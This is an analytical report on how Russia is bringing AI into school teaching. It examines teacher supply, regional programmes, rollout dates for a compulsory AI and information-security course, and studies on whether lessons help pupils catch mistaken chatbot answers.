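The modest machine that Sverdlovsk region requires for the olympiad's AI track, with four gigabytes of memory, is a useful test of what an ordinary school computer could do. A common beginner's project is a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each picture has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If the network passes them to a layer of 128 neurons and then to ten outputs, one for each digit, the number of weights and added constants is

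(784 × 128 + 128) + (128 × 10 + 10) = 101,770

These take up about 0.4 megabytes at four bytes each. The usual training set of 60,000 pictures takes up about another 190 megabytes in the form the program uses. All of this fits easily into four gigabytes, even with the operating system and a browser running.

Training time isn't a serious obstacle either. For each picture, the program calculates the output and then the derivatives, which takes roughly 600,000 additions and multiplications. One pass through all 60,000 pictures takes about 36 billion operations, or about 18 seconds on a slow processor that manages two billion a second. Five or ten passes are usually enough for a respectable result, so a pupil can train a working network in a couple of minutes.

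Even a fairly small language model may have seven billion weights. At two bytes each, they need 14 gigabytes, more than three times the memory of the olympiad machine. Shrinking the weights to half a byte each reduces this to 3.5 gigabytes, which still leaves almost no memory for anything else. Schools that want pupils to work with a good language model will have to use one over the internet.

Sending questions and receiving answers as text requires a steady connection more than a fast one. The two neural-network libraries are much bigger, but a teacher with poor internet at school can download them once elsewhere and bring them in on a memory stick. Old software may cause more trouble than a slow machine. Current versions of Python don't support Windows 7, and neither library supports 32-bit systems. A computer that handles spreadsheets well may therefore need a new operating system before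 it can run the programs in the new standard.

Russia's health regulator limits pupils to 25 minutes of computer use per lesson, according to Коммерсантъ's *Курс по ИИ станет обязательным для школьников 5–11-х классов* (2026). The short article mentions no exceptions by grade. If the limit applies to grades 10 and 11, the advanced course's 272 lessons allow about 113 hours at a computer over two years, for all of informatics. Teachers would have to fill the rest of each lesson with work on paper or at the blackboard, which suits calculating a training step by hand but makes it hard to finish a difficult program.

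### How many teachers there are

Russian schools had 12,000 vacancies at the start of the 2026/27 school year, equal to 1.1% of all teachers, according to ministry figures reported in РИА Новости's *Доля открытых вакансий в школах не должна превышать 1% к 2030 году* (2026). These figures imply a total of about 1.1 million teachers. The ministry wants to cut the share to 1% or less by 2030, which on present numbers would mean filling only about a thousand more posts. It also wants young specialists to make up at least 40% of staff by then.

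The figures cover all subjects. No national count of informatics teachers or breakdown of their ages has turned up. The personal-finance magazine Т—Ж came closer in *В школах не хватает 11,5 тысяч учителей* (2026), which analysed every teaching vacancy on the state job portal and found 11,500 openings for subject teachers, near the ministry's total.

Mathematics had the most teacher vacancies, with 2,749, followed by Russian language and literature with 1,657, physics with 1,150 and foreign languages with 1,105. Informatics is not among these four, so it presumably had fewer than 1,105 vacancies nationwide. Т—Ж reports that it ranks third in some regions but does not name them. The shortage of mathematics teachers matters for informatics too, because in many schools the same person could teach both. Schools will usually cover mathematics first, as it is a compulsory exam subject.

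Vacancy counts can make the supply of teachers look better than it is, because a school may have nothing to advertise if its physics teacher takes over a departing colleague's informatics lessons. This seems to be common. According to Т—Ж, the average teacher held more than one and a half posts in 2025/26, and in some regions the average was 1.8 or even two. A full post is 18 lessons a week, so a teacher with one and a half posts has 27, plus marking and preparation, which leaves little time to learn PyTorch.

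Low pay makes it harder to recruit teachers who already know artificial intelligence. The average advertised salary was 40,782 roubles a month, while the average Russian wage in June 2026 was 114,743. Bonuses and regional supplements raise teachers' actual earnings, but Т—Ж found that they do not close the gap. The problem is likely to be worse in informatics than in most subjects, because graduates who can train a model have better-paid options. Analysts quoted by the magazine also mention an ageing workforce and the small number of young people entering the profession.

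### Trained to use AI or to teach it

A free federal course, "Artificial Intelligence in the Teacher's Work", started with the new school year and was due to reach 250,000 teachers, almost a quarter of all teachers, by the end of 2026. The education ministry runs it with the digital ministry and the State University of Education. The education ministry separately reported that more than 252,000 educators had completed AI courses since January. That count starts months before the federal course did, so it may include people from other programmes, such as Yandex's. Adding the two figures together would probably count some teachers twice.

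The course trains teachers to use AI in any subject. They first learn how language models work and then use them to prepare lessons, presentations and exercises of varying difficulty, according to Агентство «Москва». Mathematics teachers make animations that show how a theorem works, while biology and geography teachers illustrate natural processes. In *Российские учителя проходят курсы по работе с ИИ* (2026), Агранович interviewed three teachers who had taken the course, one of chemistry, one of Russian, and one of a foreign language and mathematics. The chemistry teacher said generating exercises on topics such as the structure of the atom saved her hours of preparation.

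Sergei Gerashchenko, a director at the university that runs the course, told Agranovich that it covers the strengths of neural networks and where they often go wrong. Graduates should be able to explain language models in simple words and check what the models produce. These skills could be most of what a teacher of basic-level informatics needs for the job.

Teachers of an advanced class need to know more than how to write good prompts, because they have to help pupils fix their programs. Suppose a pupil has a table with three columns (distance, means of transport and time of departure) and a network whose first layer expects two numbers. The program stops with an error about the shapes of two matrices. The teacher has to recognise the mismatch and ask whether the pupil meant to use the third column. It is harder to help when a program runs without an error message but gives absurd predictions,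 perhaps because the pupil left some distances in metres. A chatbot can now find many such errors, which helps a beginner a great deal, but the teacher still has to know whether the correction makes sense.

The ministry has not published the number of informatics teachers who have learned to teach machine learning, as opposed to using AI tools themselves, so the 252,000 may include many such teachers or very few.

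### Tatarstan's 623 informatics teachers

Tatarstan, a republic on the Volga, is one of the few regions with a published training figure specifically for informatics teachers. Free training for 623 of them was due to begin in August 2026 and last about nine months, according to Realnoe Vremya's *Ilya Nachvin* (2026), a report on a briefing by the republic's minister of digital development. The best 239 are to run AI clubs for grades 5 to 7 in 100 schools that specialise in engineering. The clubs should take in more than 3,500 pupils a year.

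The clubs average about 35 pupils per school and 15 per leader, a comfortable size for practical work. Pupils in grades 5 and 6 learn to use neural networks for simple projects, texts and presentations. In grade 7 they build AI agents in a visual constructor, arranging ready-made blocks instead of writing code. This introduces the subject gently, but it is quite different from the Python programming that the advanced course requires.

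The clubs were to open in the 2026/27 school year, so their leaders would have to start teaching well before finishing a course that lasts until about spring. They could, however, try out a lesson in the same week they learned it. The republic also planned a congress of informatics teachers for 4 December, where club leaders would share what had worked.

Tatarstan has set aside five billion roubles for its AI programme from 2026 to 2030, or one billion a year. The money must also cover computing equipment, research laboratories and projects in farming and medicine, and Realnoe Vremya does not report how much will go to schools. Still, few regions could match the commitment. The programme also builds on unusually strong schools, whose pupils had already done well in the national olympiad.

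The other 384 teachers won't lead clubs in these schools, but some of them presumably teach grades 10 and 11, so their training may matter as much to advanced informatics as the clubs do. Whether they benefit depends on what the course covers. Nine months is enough time to teach machine learning as well as prompts, but Nachvin's briefing did not specify the syllabus.

### Two schools at Skolkovo

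Skolkovo, a state-backed technology centre on the edge of Moscow, announced in May 2026 that AI lessons would be compulsory in every grade from 1 to 11 at two schools from 1 September (Skolkovo, 2026). The schools are Skolkovo International Gymnasium and the SKOLKA Innovation School. Skolkovo calls this Russia's first continuous AI programme for all eleven grades, while the AI Alliance describes its own textbooks as the first comprehensive school course on AI. Both claims could be true because they define the grades differently.

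Young children at the two schools learn how AI works, how to write prompts and how to question the AI's answers. Older pupils move on to algorithms, the basics of machine learning, ethics and careers, and finish with projects. Avito, a large classified-advertising site, helped develop the curriculum, as did a Chinese university that Skolkovo does not name. In May, Avito's specialists also took part in trial lessons for grades 1 to 4, explaining neural networks with examples from the company's work.

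The schools have advantages that hardly any others could copy, including a technology park that wrote the teaching method and engineers who can come into the classroom. Success there would show that AI can be taught from the first grade when such people are available, but it would be little evidence that an ordinary school with one informatics teacher could do the same.

Skolkovo's teaching materials could reach more schools than its engineers, since other schools may use them free of charge in supplementary classes. Lesson plans, worksheets and advice for grades 1 to 4 were already online in May, but the materials for older pupils were only to appear in stages from September. Upper secondary pupils had to wait longer than the youngest children, as they did for the approved textbooks.

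### A village school

No survey of AI teaching in rural schools has turned up, so the comparison relies on individual documents and some arithmetic. In August 2025, the small school in the village of Rysevo approved a programme for an extracurricular grade 6 course called "Artificial Intelligence", nine months before Kravtsov's announcement and a year before the AI textbooks became available. The approval doesn't show whether the lessons went well, and one keen school is not enough to show what thousands of others do.

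According to the Rysevo document, a single group of teachers covering informatics, mathematics and the natural sciences reviewed the programme before the head signed it. A large city school might have separate departments for these subjects, but a village teacher who wants advice on a neural network may have only a biologist and a mathematician to ask.

Such schools rarely have a full-time informatics teacher because they have too few informatics lessons to fill the post. With one class in each grade, there are three compulsory lessons a week across grades 7 to 9, and basic informatics in grades 10 and 11 adds two, for a total of less than a third of a full post. If both upper grades took informatics at the advanced level instead, the total would rise to 11, still seven short of a full post. The school has to give the teacher another subject, or give informatics to someone who mainly teaches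 something else. With so few lessons, it could not adopt Tatarstan's model of two or three club leaders per school, whatever its budget.

Equipment is a smaller obstacle to teaching AI than to teaching some other fields. According to the notice to teachers about the four tracks, when robotics joined the informatics olympiad, one municipality dropped the practical round at the school stage because it could not equip all its schools equally. For AI, a village school with a few 64-bit computers can run Python and train a small neural network as well as a lyceum can.

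Sharing a teacher would help village schools more than buying computers. Russian law lets schools teach part of a programme jointly, so five village schools with three interested pupils each could form one advanced online class, taught by someone who has trained AI models. The pupils would need a reliable connection and an adult in the room, and the schools would have to schedule the class for the same four hours each week.

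## Whether such lessons teach pupils to judge AI answers

In May Kravtsov promised that advanced pupils would learn to understand neural networks and spot mistakes in AI answers. Recent studies offer some evidence on whether lessons on how AI works help pupils find such mistakes.

### How many Russian pupils use AI

Many Russian teenagers started using AI before they had lessons on it. Between February and April 2026, the association that runs the student olympiad "I am a Professional" surveyed 600 pupils aged 14 and 15 online. www1.ru's *The First Generation to Grow Up with Neural Networks* reported that 78% used neural networks, 71% used them for schoolwork such as essays, problems and explanations, and 53% used them in place of a search engine. Chatbots usually give one fluent answer rather than a list of sites that may disagree.

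Andrei Sidenko, who heads the security company Kaspersky's work on children's online safety, gave a much lower figure. He said that 26% of schoolchildren over ten used neural networks, including for homework, according to www1.ru's *Artificial intelligence vs immature intelligence*.

Age explains part of the gap, since eleven-year-olds probably use AI less than fifteen-year-olds, but it can't explain all of it. If Kaspersky's 26% average covers ages 11 to 17 evenly, and 78% of pupils aged 14 and 15 used AI, then only about 5% of the others did. That is implausibly low for a group that includes sixteen-year-olds.

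The dates of the surveys probably matter more. AI use has spread quickly, so a survey taken even a year or two earlier could give a far lower figure. The article gives no date for Kaspersky's survey.

The wording of a survey question can make as much difference. In an HSE survey summarised in *Сценарии влияния ИИ на образование* (АНО «Цифровая экономика», 2026), 87% of university students used AI in their studies but only 10.7% used it every day. Either figure could be reported as the share of students who "use AI". Children asked about neural networks may also not count voice assistants or the AI summaries above their search results.

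The two organisations may also have reached different kinds of children. Pupils who answer an online survey from an olympiad organiser are perhaps keener on technology than their classmates, so the 78% is a reasonable sign that AI use is common at that age, but not a precise national estimate.

Neither figure shows whether pupils check the answers they get. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) offers a hint from university students, although they are older and have had more practice. It looked at how they detect hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. More than half of the students' comments described relying on intuition instead of any systematic check. Intuition is a poor guide here because a chatbot's false answers usually read as smoothly as its true ones.

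### A workshop in France

Some researchers who study AI in schools teach pupils about AI and test what they understand or how they treat its answers. Others have pupils use AI to learn another subject, such as mathematics, and test them on that subject. Only the first kind of study can test Kravtsov's promise.

Much of the older research on AI lessons predates ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022. For example, Lee and Kwon's 2024 review, cited in *AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education* (2025), covered AI lessons in schools from 2018 to 2023.

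The most encouraging recent result comes from *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), which tested a two-hour French middle-school workshop on how chatbots work and fail. Pupils discussed common faults in chatbot answers. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the reply and revised the prompt if necessary.

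Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended and 40 who had not, all in the grades for ages 13 to 15, worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, and the researchers didn't tell the pupils this.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a prompt that lacked information | 51.5% | 66.7% |
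| Asked a follow-up question after accepting one | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.38 | 10.29 |

The difference in follow-up questions is large, with an effect size (*d*) of 0.80, meaning that the two averages are 0.80 standard deviations apart. A standard deviation is a common measure of how widely results vary. The gain in the final score is much smaller, about 0.3 standard deviations. Pupils who had attended were also better at judging whether the chatbot's replies were correct.

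Clerc and colleagues measured what pupils did and also gave them a questionnaire on their attitudes to AI, including how well they knew its limits and how far they trusted it. The answers had almost no relation to the pupils' final scores. Only asking pupils after a course whether they feel more critical may therefore reveal very little.

The result calls for caution. Which classes attended depended on the school's timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils went to the workshop but missed the test, and if they were the less diligent ones, their absence makes the workshop look more effective than it was. Nobody tested the pupils again months later to see whether any effect lasted.

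The task also gave pupils a clue they often won't have. The chatbot's poor answers came mostly from poor prompts, so a pupil who reread the question could see that something was missing. But a chatbot can also give a false answer to a clear question. To catch that, pupils need to know the subject or check another source, and the researchers deliberately excluded fact-checking against outside sources from the workshop.

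### Wrong answers in Estonia

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports a test of something closer to what Kravtsov promised. The researchers gave 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school eight mathematical puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer. Four of the answers were wrong. The researchers randomly chose 19 pupils to read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. The other 17 read only a general introduction.

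On average, pupils accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers. One puzzle was to find the heaviest object from the combined weights of pairs of objects. In its working, ChatGPT gave one object a weight of minus 200 grams, but 19 of the 36 pupils accepted its answer.

| | Full text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Good decisions overall | 57.2% | 62.5% |

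The last row, calculated from the other two, combines accepting right answers with rejecting wrong ones. The full text made pupils more suspicious of AI answers but no better at judging them. They accepted slightly fewer wrong answers (*d* = 0.25), a difference that could easily be due to chance, and rejected more right ones (*d* = 0.78), a difference that was statistically significant.

The second row matters too, because a pupil who rejects everything a chatbot produces will catch every mistake but get no use from the chatbot. As the models improve, such a pupil rejects more correct answers. If nine answers in ten were right and pupils behaved as they did in this experiment, those who had read the full text would make a good decision about 62% of the time and the others about 77%.

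However, the experiment had so few pupils that it could have missed a real benefit. The results are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise in wrong answers accepted. The pupils also spent only about four minutes on the full text, far less time than a course would take. Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both mistakes. The wrong answers date from 2024, and today's models would probably solve most of these puzzles. Pupils now see fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to find.

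General warnings have failed elsewhere too. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau ran two experiments in which people classified images with help from an AI system whose advice got worse as the task went on. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to lower it, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from the researchers' centre, TRR 318.

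Pupils may also respond by using AI only for familiar topics. *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (Sivenas, 2025) describes an eight-hour course for 109 Greek sixteen-year-olds that included tasks designed to make the chatbot hallucinate. Afterwards, 36 of them were interviewed, and many said they now used AI only for topics they knew well enough to check. This is a sensible way to avoid mistakes, but it excludes the questions on which pupils most need help. The study measured attitudes and anxiety, so it can't show whether the pupils became better at finding errors.

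### What training a model adds

The draft of the 2027 standard expects advanced pupils to train a neural network, but pupils did not do this in any of these three courses. The closest evidence comes from first-year university students in Finland, so it may not carry over to schools. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (Pope and Tedre, 2026) describes how 162 students trained a very small language model in a web browser. They chose the texts, started the training and watched random letters gradually turn into something like sentences. The smallest version needs 0.24 gigabytes of memory and is meant for ordinary student laptops, so many schools could probably use it.

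Before and after the exercise, students explained why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text. The share who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%. Misconceptions, such as the idea that the model had searched the web badly, fell from 37 mentions to 10. The later explanations are better, but there was no comparison group, and students who have just chosen training data for homework will naturally mention it.

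A school study from Hong Kong supports the same conclusion. *Teaching Machine Learning to Senior Primary Students* reports on a six-hour course in which 145 sixth-graders worked with small robots and learned about neural networks and other methods. Their understanding of machine learning improved significantly by the end of the course.

Knowing how a model works could help pupils predict where mistakes are likely and decide which answers to check first. Anyone who has built a model that counts words will expect a chatbot to do better on Pushkin, about whom people have written a great deal, than on the history of a small village. They would also expect mistakes about events after the chatbot's training ended, unless it can search the web.

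*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) cites an international survey in which teachers who understood AI more deeply saw both more benefits and more reasons for concern. Seeing both is closer to good judgement than general distrust is, though a survey can't show that deeper understanding caused these views.

To test Kravtsov's promise directly, researchers would need to assign classes at random to three groups. One group would learn how neural networks are built and trained, another would practise checking chatbot answers, and the third would have ordinary informatics lessons. All the pupils would then judge the same real chatbot answers on history, physics and other subjects, most of them right and some wrong, and would do so again six months later. Researchers would have to count the right answers that pupils rejected as well as the mistakes they caught. If the first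 group did no better than the third, the lessons would not have done what Kravtsov promised.

Until someone runs such a trial, practice in checking AI answers looks like the better use of a few lessons, though an advanced class has time to train a model as well. The French workshop changed what pupils did within two days, while the studies of training a model have so far shown only that learners explain it better.

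### Yandex's ten points

When the AI Alliance announced the school textbooks in February, Daria Kozlova, Yandex's director of education, cited company data to say that regular practice with Yandex's AI tools enables pupils to score over 10 points above the average on the Unified State Exam. The announcement doesn't give the exam subject, the number of pupils or the method of comparison.

Even if the figure is exactly right, it doesn't show that the tools caused the difference. Take 100 pupils, 20 of whom are hard-working and would score 70 whatever they used. The other 80 would score 55. The average is

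(20 × 70 + 80 × 55) / 100 = 58

If the 20 hard-working pupils practise regularly with an AI tool that has no effect, they still score 70. That is 12 points above the average, so the company can truthfully report a gap of over 10 points.

Pupils who choose to practise every week probably differ from the rest. They may have more ambitious plans, better teachers or parents who pay for a tutor. Counting only "regular" users adds to the problem, because it excludes pupils who tried the tool and gave up. Comparing users with non-users who had the same marks a year earlier would help, but it would not remove differences in motivation.

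Yandex could test the tool's effect by randomly giving access to half of the pupils who want it and comparing the exam results of the two halves. The comparison must include pupils who got access but never used it, because pupils who choose to use the tool may differ from those who don't.

Such a trial wouldn't have to be large. If exam scores have a standard deviation of about 20 points, 65 pupils in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of ten points. If only half of those with access used the tool, the average gain would shrink to five points and each group would need about 250 pupils, which a company with Yandex's reach could easily find.

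Trials of other tools have had mixed results. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) brings together randomised trials, including one in which 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 learned Python over ten sessions. Those with an AI code generator did far better during training, by 1.67 standard deviations. On a test without it immediately afterwards, they scored 61.3%, compared with 62.9% for the others. A week later, they were marginally better at modifying code.

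Guidance may affect whether AI assistance helps students learn. In another trial from the same paper, 95 undergraduates revised construction engineering with lecture slides alone, with an AI assistant, or with the assistant and a set prompt structure. On a test taken without AI, students who used the assistant without the prompt structure scored about the same as those who used only slides (a difference of 0.09 standard deviations), while those given the structure scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than the slides group.

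Unrestricted access can also do harm. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* cites a field experiment with high-school pupils who had used a GPT model for learning. Their quantitative reasoning scores fell by nearly 20% when they later took a test without it.

Yandex's tools may well help some pupils, particularly if the tools make them work through a problem before showing the answer, but the ten points are not evidence for or against this.

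### The Russian debate

The Russian public is fairly pessimistic about AI's effect on learning. In a poll by the state-owned pollster VTsIOM, which the АНО «Цифровая экономика» report also cites, 46% expected AI to worsen the quality of what pupils learn and 24% expected AI to improve it. The most common fear, shared by 36%, was that pupils would decline intellectually because they had less mental work to do.

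Elena Kazakova, who helped create the AI textbooks, discussed such fears with Yaroslav Kuzminov, the academic supervisor of HSE, in *We Should Foster a Culture of Critical Attitude towards Artificial Intelligence* (Kazakova and Kuzminov, 2025). Neither wants to keep AI out of schools. Kuzminov compares fighting it to going back to copying books by hand after Gutenberg.

Kazakova worries most that people will hand over their choices along with their thinking. She says pupils who pass a mental task to a machine need a new one in its place, just as people began going to the gym when they gave up physical labour. She wants pupils to have the courage to add to AI answers and dispute them.

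The Estonian experiment suggests that a critical attitude alone is not enough, since pupils can also argue with correct answers. To test Kazakova's view, researchers could spend a year following classes that regularly dispute AI answers and similar classes that don't, then compare how well both reason without a computer.

Kuzminov predicts that AI will widen the gap between pupils, leaving hardly anyone in the middle. Able pupils will test the model, while weak ones will use its answers directly because they cannot check them. A survey of 319 knowledge workers by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, summarised in the АНО «Цифровая экономика» report, offers some indirect support. Workers who were confident in their own knowledge examined AI output more carefully, and those who trusted AI more were less critical. But these were adults describing their own habits. A trial that gave AI to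 randomly chosen pupils and reported the results separately for strong and weak ones would be a better test.

He proposes extra marks for pupils who can spot flaws and hallucinations in AI answers, but this could make the problem worse. By his own argument, pupils who already do well are best able to do this, so they would get most of the extra marks. Teaching every pupil how to check AI answers would better address the problem he describes.

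Taras Pashchenko, an education specialist at HSE, argues most bluntly that AI harms pupils, in slides titled *Умные технологии – глупые ученики?* ("Smart technologies, stupid pupils?"). He writes that 70% of students don't analyse AI answers that look plausible, and attributes this to a 2023 MIT study without giving a reference. He also cites research by Gerlich on the "atrophy" of critical thinking. That research used surveys and interviews with 666 people, so it can't show whether using AI weakens critical thinking or whether people who think less critically use AI more.

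Pashchenko's practical advice is better than his statistics. He suggests that a pupil write a draft with AI, the teacher or classmates look for inaccuracies in it, and the pupil then rewrite the work without AI. This gives pupils real errors to find and makes them do some of the thinking themselves. A school could test this method by comparing these classes with others that write without AI from the start, and giving both an unaided essay at the end of term.

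Kravtsov warned in August, according to Парламентская газета, about pupils who delegate their schoolwork completely to a neural network. Limited to complete delegation, the warning is hard to dispute. Most homework done with AI probably involves only partial help, such as a hint, an explanation or a correction.

The ministry could test how much AI help is too much by randomly assigning classes to do a term's homework with no AI, with hints only or with full solutions, and then giving them all the same test without AI. The results would help teachers give pupils more useful advice than not to hand everything over to AI.

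## The separate AI course planned for all pupils

Pupils take advanced informatics only if they choose it and their school offers it. On 21 August 2026, fifteen days after his ministry had ruled out compulsory AI lessons, Kravtsov backed an AI programme for all pupils, outside regular subject lessons. RT reported that evening that the ministry planned to start the course, called "Artificial Intelligence and Information Security", in all schools in the second quarter of the 2026/27 school year. That quarter begins in early November, so schools would have had about ten weeks to prepare.

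### A proposal from Tver

The proposal came from Alexei Morozov, an informatics teacher at gymnasium No. 12 in Tver, north-west of Moscow, according to *Минпросвещения вводит курс по искусственному интеллекту для школьников* (Санкт-Петербургские ведомости, 2026). It is unclear where he put it to the minister. His proposal may have been more an occasion for the course than the source of the idea, since www1.ru had already described courses on AI and information security in February as part of a long-term state strategy for digital independence, which would also train future IT specialists.

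In February, some people wanted children to learn the basics of information security as soon as they had a phone or tablet, while others preferred to wait until age 12. The ministry's course starts in grade 5, when most pupils are about 11.

In early September, Санкт-Петербургские ведомости described the course as extracurricular, without marks and optional. On 9 October, Kravtsov told a forum in Innopolis, a technology town in Tatarstan, that a thousand schools, including some in Tatarstan, would try out the course from the second quarter. He said it would be compulsory for grades 5 to 11 in every school from the following September, РИА Новости reported. No official explanation has been found for making the course compulsory or for limiting the November start, previously planned for all schools, to a thousand.

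*В школах для 5–11-х классов появится внеурочный курс по ИИ и информационной безопасности* (Infox.ru, 2026) points out that the ministry announced the course as extracurricular and did not call it compulsory.

### Which start date stands

Officials gave four different start dates for all schools in under three months.

| Statement | Who made it | Start in all schools |
|---|---|---|
| 21 August | Education ministry | November 2026 |
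| 9 October | Kravtsov | September 2027, after a trial |
| 10 October | Education ministry's press office | January 2027 |
| 11 November | Kravtsov | 1 September 2027 |
| 16 November | Maksut Shadaev, digital minister | "This year" |

The ministry's press office contradicted the minister within a day, telling РИА Новости that pilot schools would begin in the second quarter and that the ministry planned to reach all schools from January 2027. A month later, on the day the trial began, Kravtsov again gave September as the date, according to RT and Ведомости.

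The timing is less clear in statements by Shadaev, whose ministry does not run schools. On 9 October he described a separate discipline, with a lesson at least once a week, as still under discussion, as Самусенко (2026) reported in *В школах России появятся уроки по искусственному интеллекту*. By 16 November he was saying that a compulsory weekly course would be introduced this year, according to the business news agency Прайм (2026) in *В российских школах введут обязательный курс по ИИ*. He may have meant the trial, which had started five days earlier, or the school year, which would fit the January date.

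The course is due to start on 1 September 2027. Kravtsov, the responsible minister, gave that date both before and after his press office said January. September is also more practical, because a January start would have left about seven weeks of trial lessons and only the New Year holidays to correct any problems.

Some schools may still start in January. Учительская газета reported that Maxim Kostenko, whose institute works on the curriculum for the ministry, said the course would be introductory until the end of the 2026/27 school year. That would be consistent with a wider voluntary start in January followed by the compulsory course in September, although nobody at the ministry has described the plan that way. No signed order setting either date has been found, and without one the ministry can change the September 2027 date again.

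### How an extracurricular course can be compulsory

The federal standard divides a Russian school's programme into ordinary lessons and extracurricular activities, and the school has to plan both. Extracurricular activities, which are not necessarily voluntary, can include a chess club, a careers course and olympiad coaching.

The ministry is modelling the AI course on "Conversations about Important Things", a weekly class on civic and patriotic subjects that schools have held since September 2022. The ministry's press office told РИА Новости that the AI course will likewise be compulsory and appear in the timetable. Schools will have to provide the class and find someone to teach it.

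Whether pupils must attend is less clear. The education law requires them to follow their school's programme and attend the classes in their study plan. But the federal standard also tells schools to consider the wishes of pupils and parents when planning extracurricular activities, which suggests that attendance is optional. Parents who objected to "Conversations about Important Things" cited the second rule, while officials cited the first. The same dispute could arise over the AI course, though it would probably be milder, since few parents will object to a lesson on avoiding fraud.

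Extracurricular courses normally carry no marks. This one was described as unmarked in September, and no later statement has changed that. A pupil who attended but learned nothing would not have a worse school-leaving certificate as a result. The ministry could ask for a project or a short test at the end of the year without giving a mark, but it has announced neither.

The course does not reduce lesson time in informatics or any other subject, because its hours come from the extracurricular allowance. The standard limits this allowance to 1,750 hours over grades 5 to 9 and 700 over grades 10 and 11, or about ten hours a week. One lesson a week for 34 weeks a year comes to 170 hours over grades 5 to 9 and 68 over grades 10 and 11, about a tenth of the allowance in both cases.

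The AI course would share this time with "Conversations about Important Things", which takes another tenth, and a weekly careers course, which has taken a further tenth for most of these pupils since 2023. Schools also use the time for their clubs. A school that coaches pupils for the olympiad's AI track would have to fit this coaching in alongside a compulsory introduction to AI that those pupils hardly need.

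An extracurricular course is also quicker to introduce. A new subject would have to be added to the federal standard and given weekly lessons taken from another subject. The ministry avoided a dispute over those lessons, but pupils can ignore the course without any effect on their marks.

### What pupils will study

No published programme for the new course, with topics and hours for each grade, has turned up. The best description comes from Kostenko's remarks to the state news agency TASS, which Крачун (2026) summarised in *Чему научат на курсе по ИИ и информационной безопасности*. Pupils will learn

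- how neural networks developed, and what Russian researchers contributed;
- where medicine, science and industry use AI;
- the law and ethics of using it;
- how to protect personal data, recognise deepfakes (convincing fake pictures, recordings or videos) and resist online fraud.

He also mentioned critical thinking, which could belong to any of these. The ministry's press office said a considerable part of the course would deal with online fraud, including fraud that uses AI. Based on this description, the topic in the second half of the course's name may get as much time as the topic in the first.

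It is reasonable to teach every child about fraud, and the teacher doesn't need to be a computer scientist. Suppose a pupil gets a voice message in which an aunt asks for money at once. It is safer to call the aunt on the number the family already has than to judge the voice by ear, because calling works however good the fake is. A teacher could also play examples of fake voices and ask the class to listen for odd pauses, but that skill will become less useful as fake voices improve.

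Checking a voice message is better than relying on suspicion. If ten of 1,000 messages are fake, a pupil who recognises nine in ten fakes but also mistakes one in ten genuine messages for a fake will suspect 9 fake messages and 99 genuine ones.

| | Pupil suspects it | Pupil trusts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Genuine | 99 | 891 | 990 |

Only nine of the 108 messages the pupil suspects, or one in twelve, are fake. After a few weeks of false alarms, most people would stop listening for pauses. A one-minute phone call settles each case. The Estonian experiment with ChatGPT's answers had a similar problem: pupils who had read about ChatGPT's faults also rejected more of its correct answers.

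The descriptions give less detail about how AI works. Valentin Klimov, who directs an institute at the nuclear university MEPhI, said the course gives children practical examples and explains what neural networks are, how they answer questions and how they generate data, as Казаков (2026) reported for Вести in *Эксперт оценил введение нового курса по ИИ и кибербезопасности в школах*. The official descriptions do not mention programming or training a model.

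Extracurricular AI courses existed before this one. A model programme from 2024, *Искусственный интеллект*, on the site where the ministry's curriculum institute publishes its materials, set out a course for lower secondary pupils, grade by grade. Schools could choose whether to use it. The village school in Rysevo had an optional 34-hour course for grade 7 as well as the one for grade 6, according to its programme of August 2025. The ministry could have built the new course on the 2024 programme, adding fraud and data protection, but it has not said whether it did.

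When the course becomes compulsory in September 2027, pupils in all seven grades will start it together, except those in the trial schools, so eleven-year-olds and seventeen-year-olds will both be beginners. Only pupils who enter grade 5 that autumn or later will take the course in the intended order, from grade 5 to grade 11, and the first of them will leave school in 2034. Older pupils need a shorter version that doesn't assume earlier lessons. Kravtsov said that classes would use a textbook developed with the AI Alliance, but he didn't explain how it would accommodate older beginners.

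### The trial in a thousand schools

Russia has roughly 40,000 schools, so the trial covers about one in forty. Neither the list of schools nor the method of choosing them appears to be public. If regions put forward their keenest schools, as they often do in trials, the results will look better than those of an average school in 2027.

Lessons began on 11 November. No results had appeared by early December, as expected after only three or four lessons. By the end of May, a class should have had about 25 lessons. The ministry will then have less than a full summer to correct the programme before the course becomes compulsory, because publishers need time to print a textbook and schools write their plans before September.

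It would help to know what the trial is meant to measure. Teachers' opinions will probably be favourable and of little use. The fraud lessons would be easy to test. With parents' consent, researchers could send a mixture of genuine and fraudulent messages to pupils inside and outside the trial and compare their reactions. This comparison will be possible only until September 2027, when the course is due to reach all schools.

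### Compared with advanced informatics

The two courses serve such different purposes that comparing their hours gives a strange result.

| | New AI course | Advanced informatics, grades 10 and 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | Everyone in grades 5 to 11, about ten million | No count; 128,000 people took the informatics exam in 2025 |
| Lessons | 1 a week, 34 a year | 4 a week, 136 a year |
| Total | 238 over seven years | 272 over two years |
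| AI content | AI and information security throughout | One topic among many |
| What pupils do | Learn what AI is and how to use it safely | Program; under the draft for 2027, also analyse data and train models |
| Assessment | No marks | Marks and an optional state exam |

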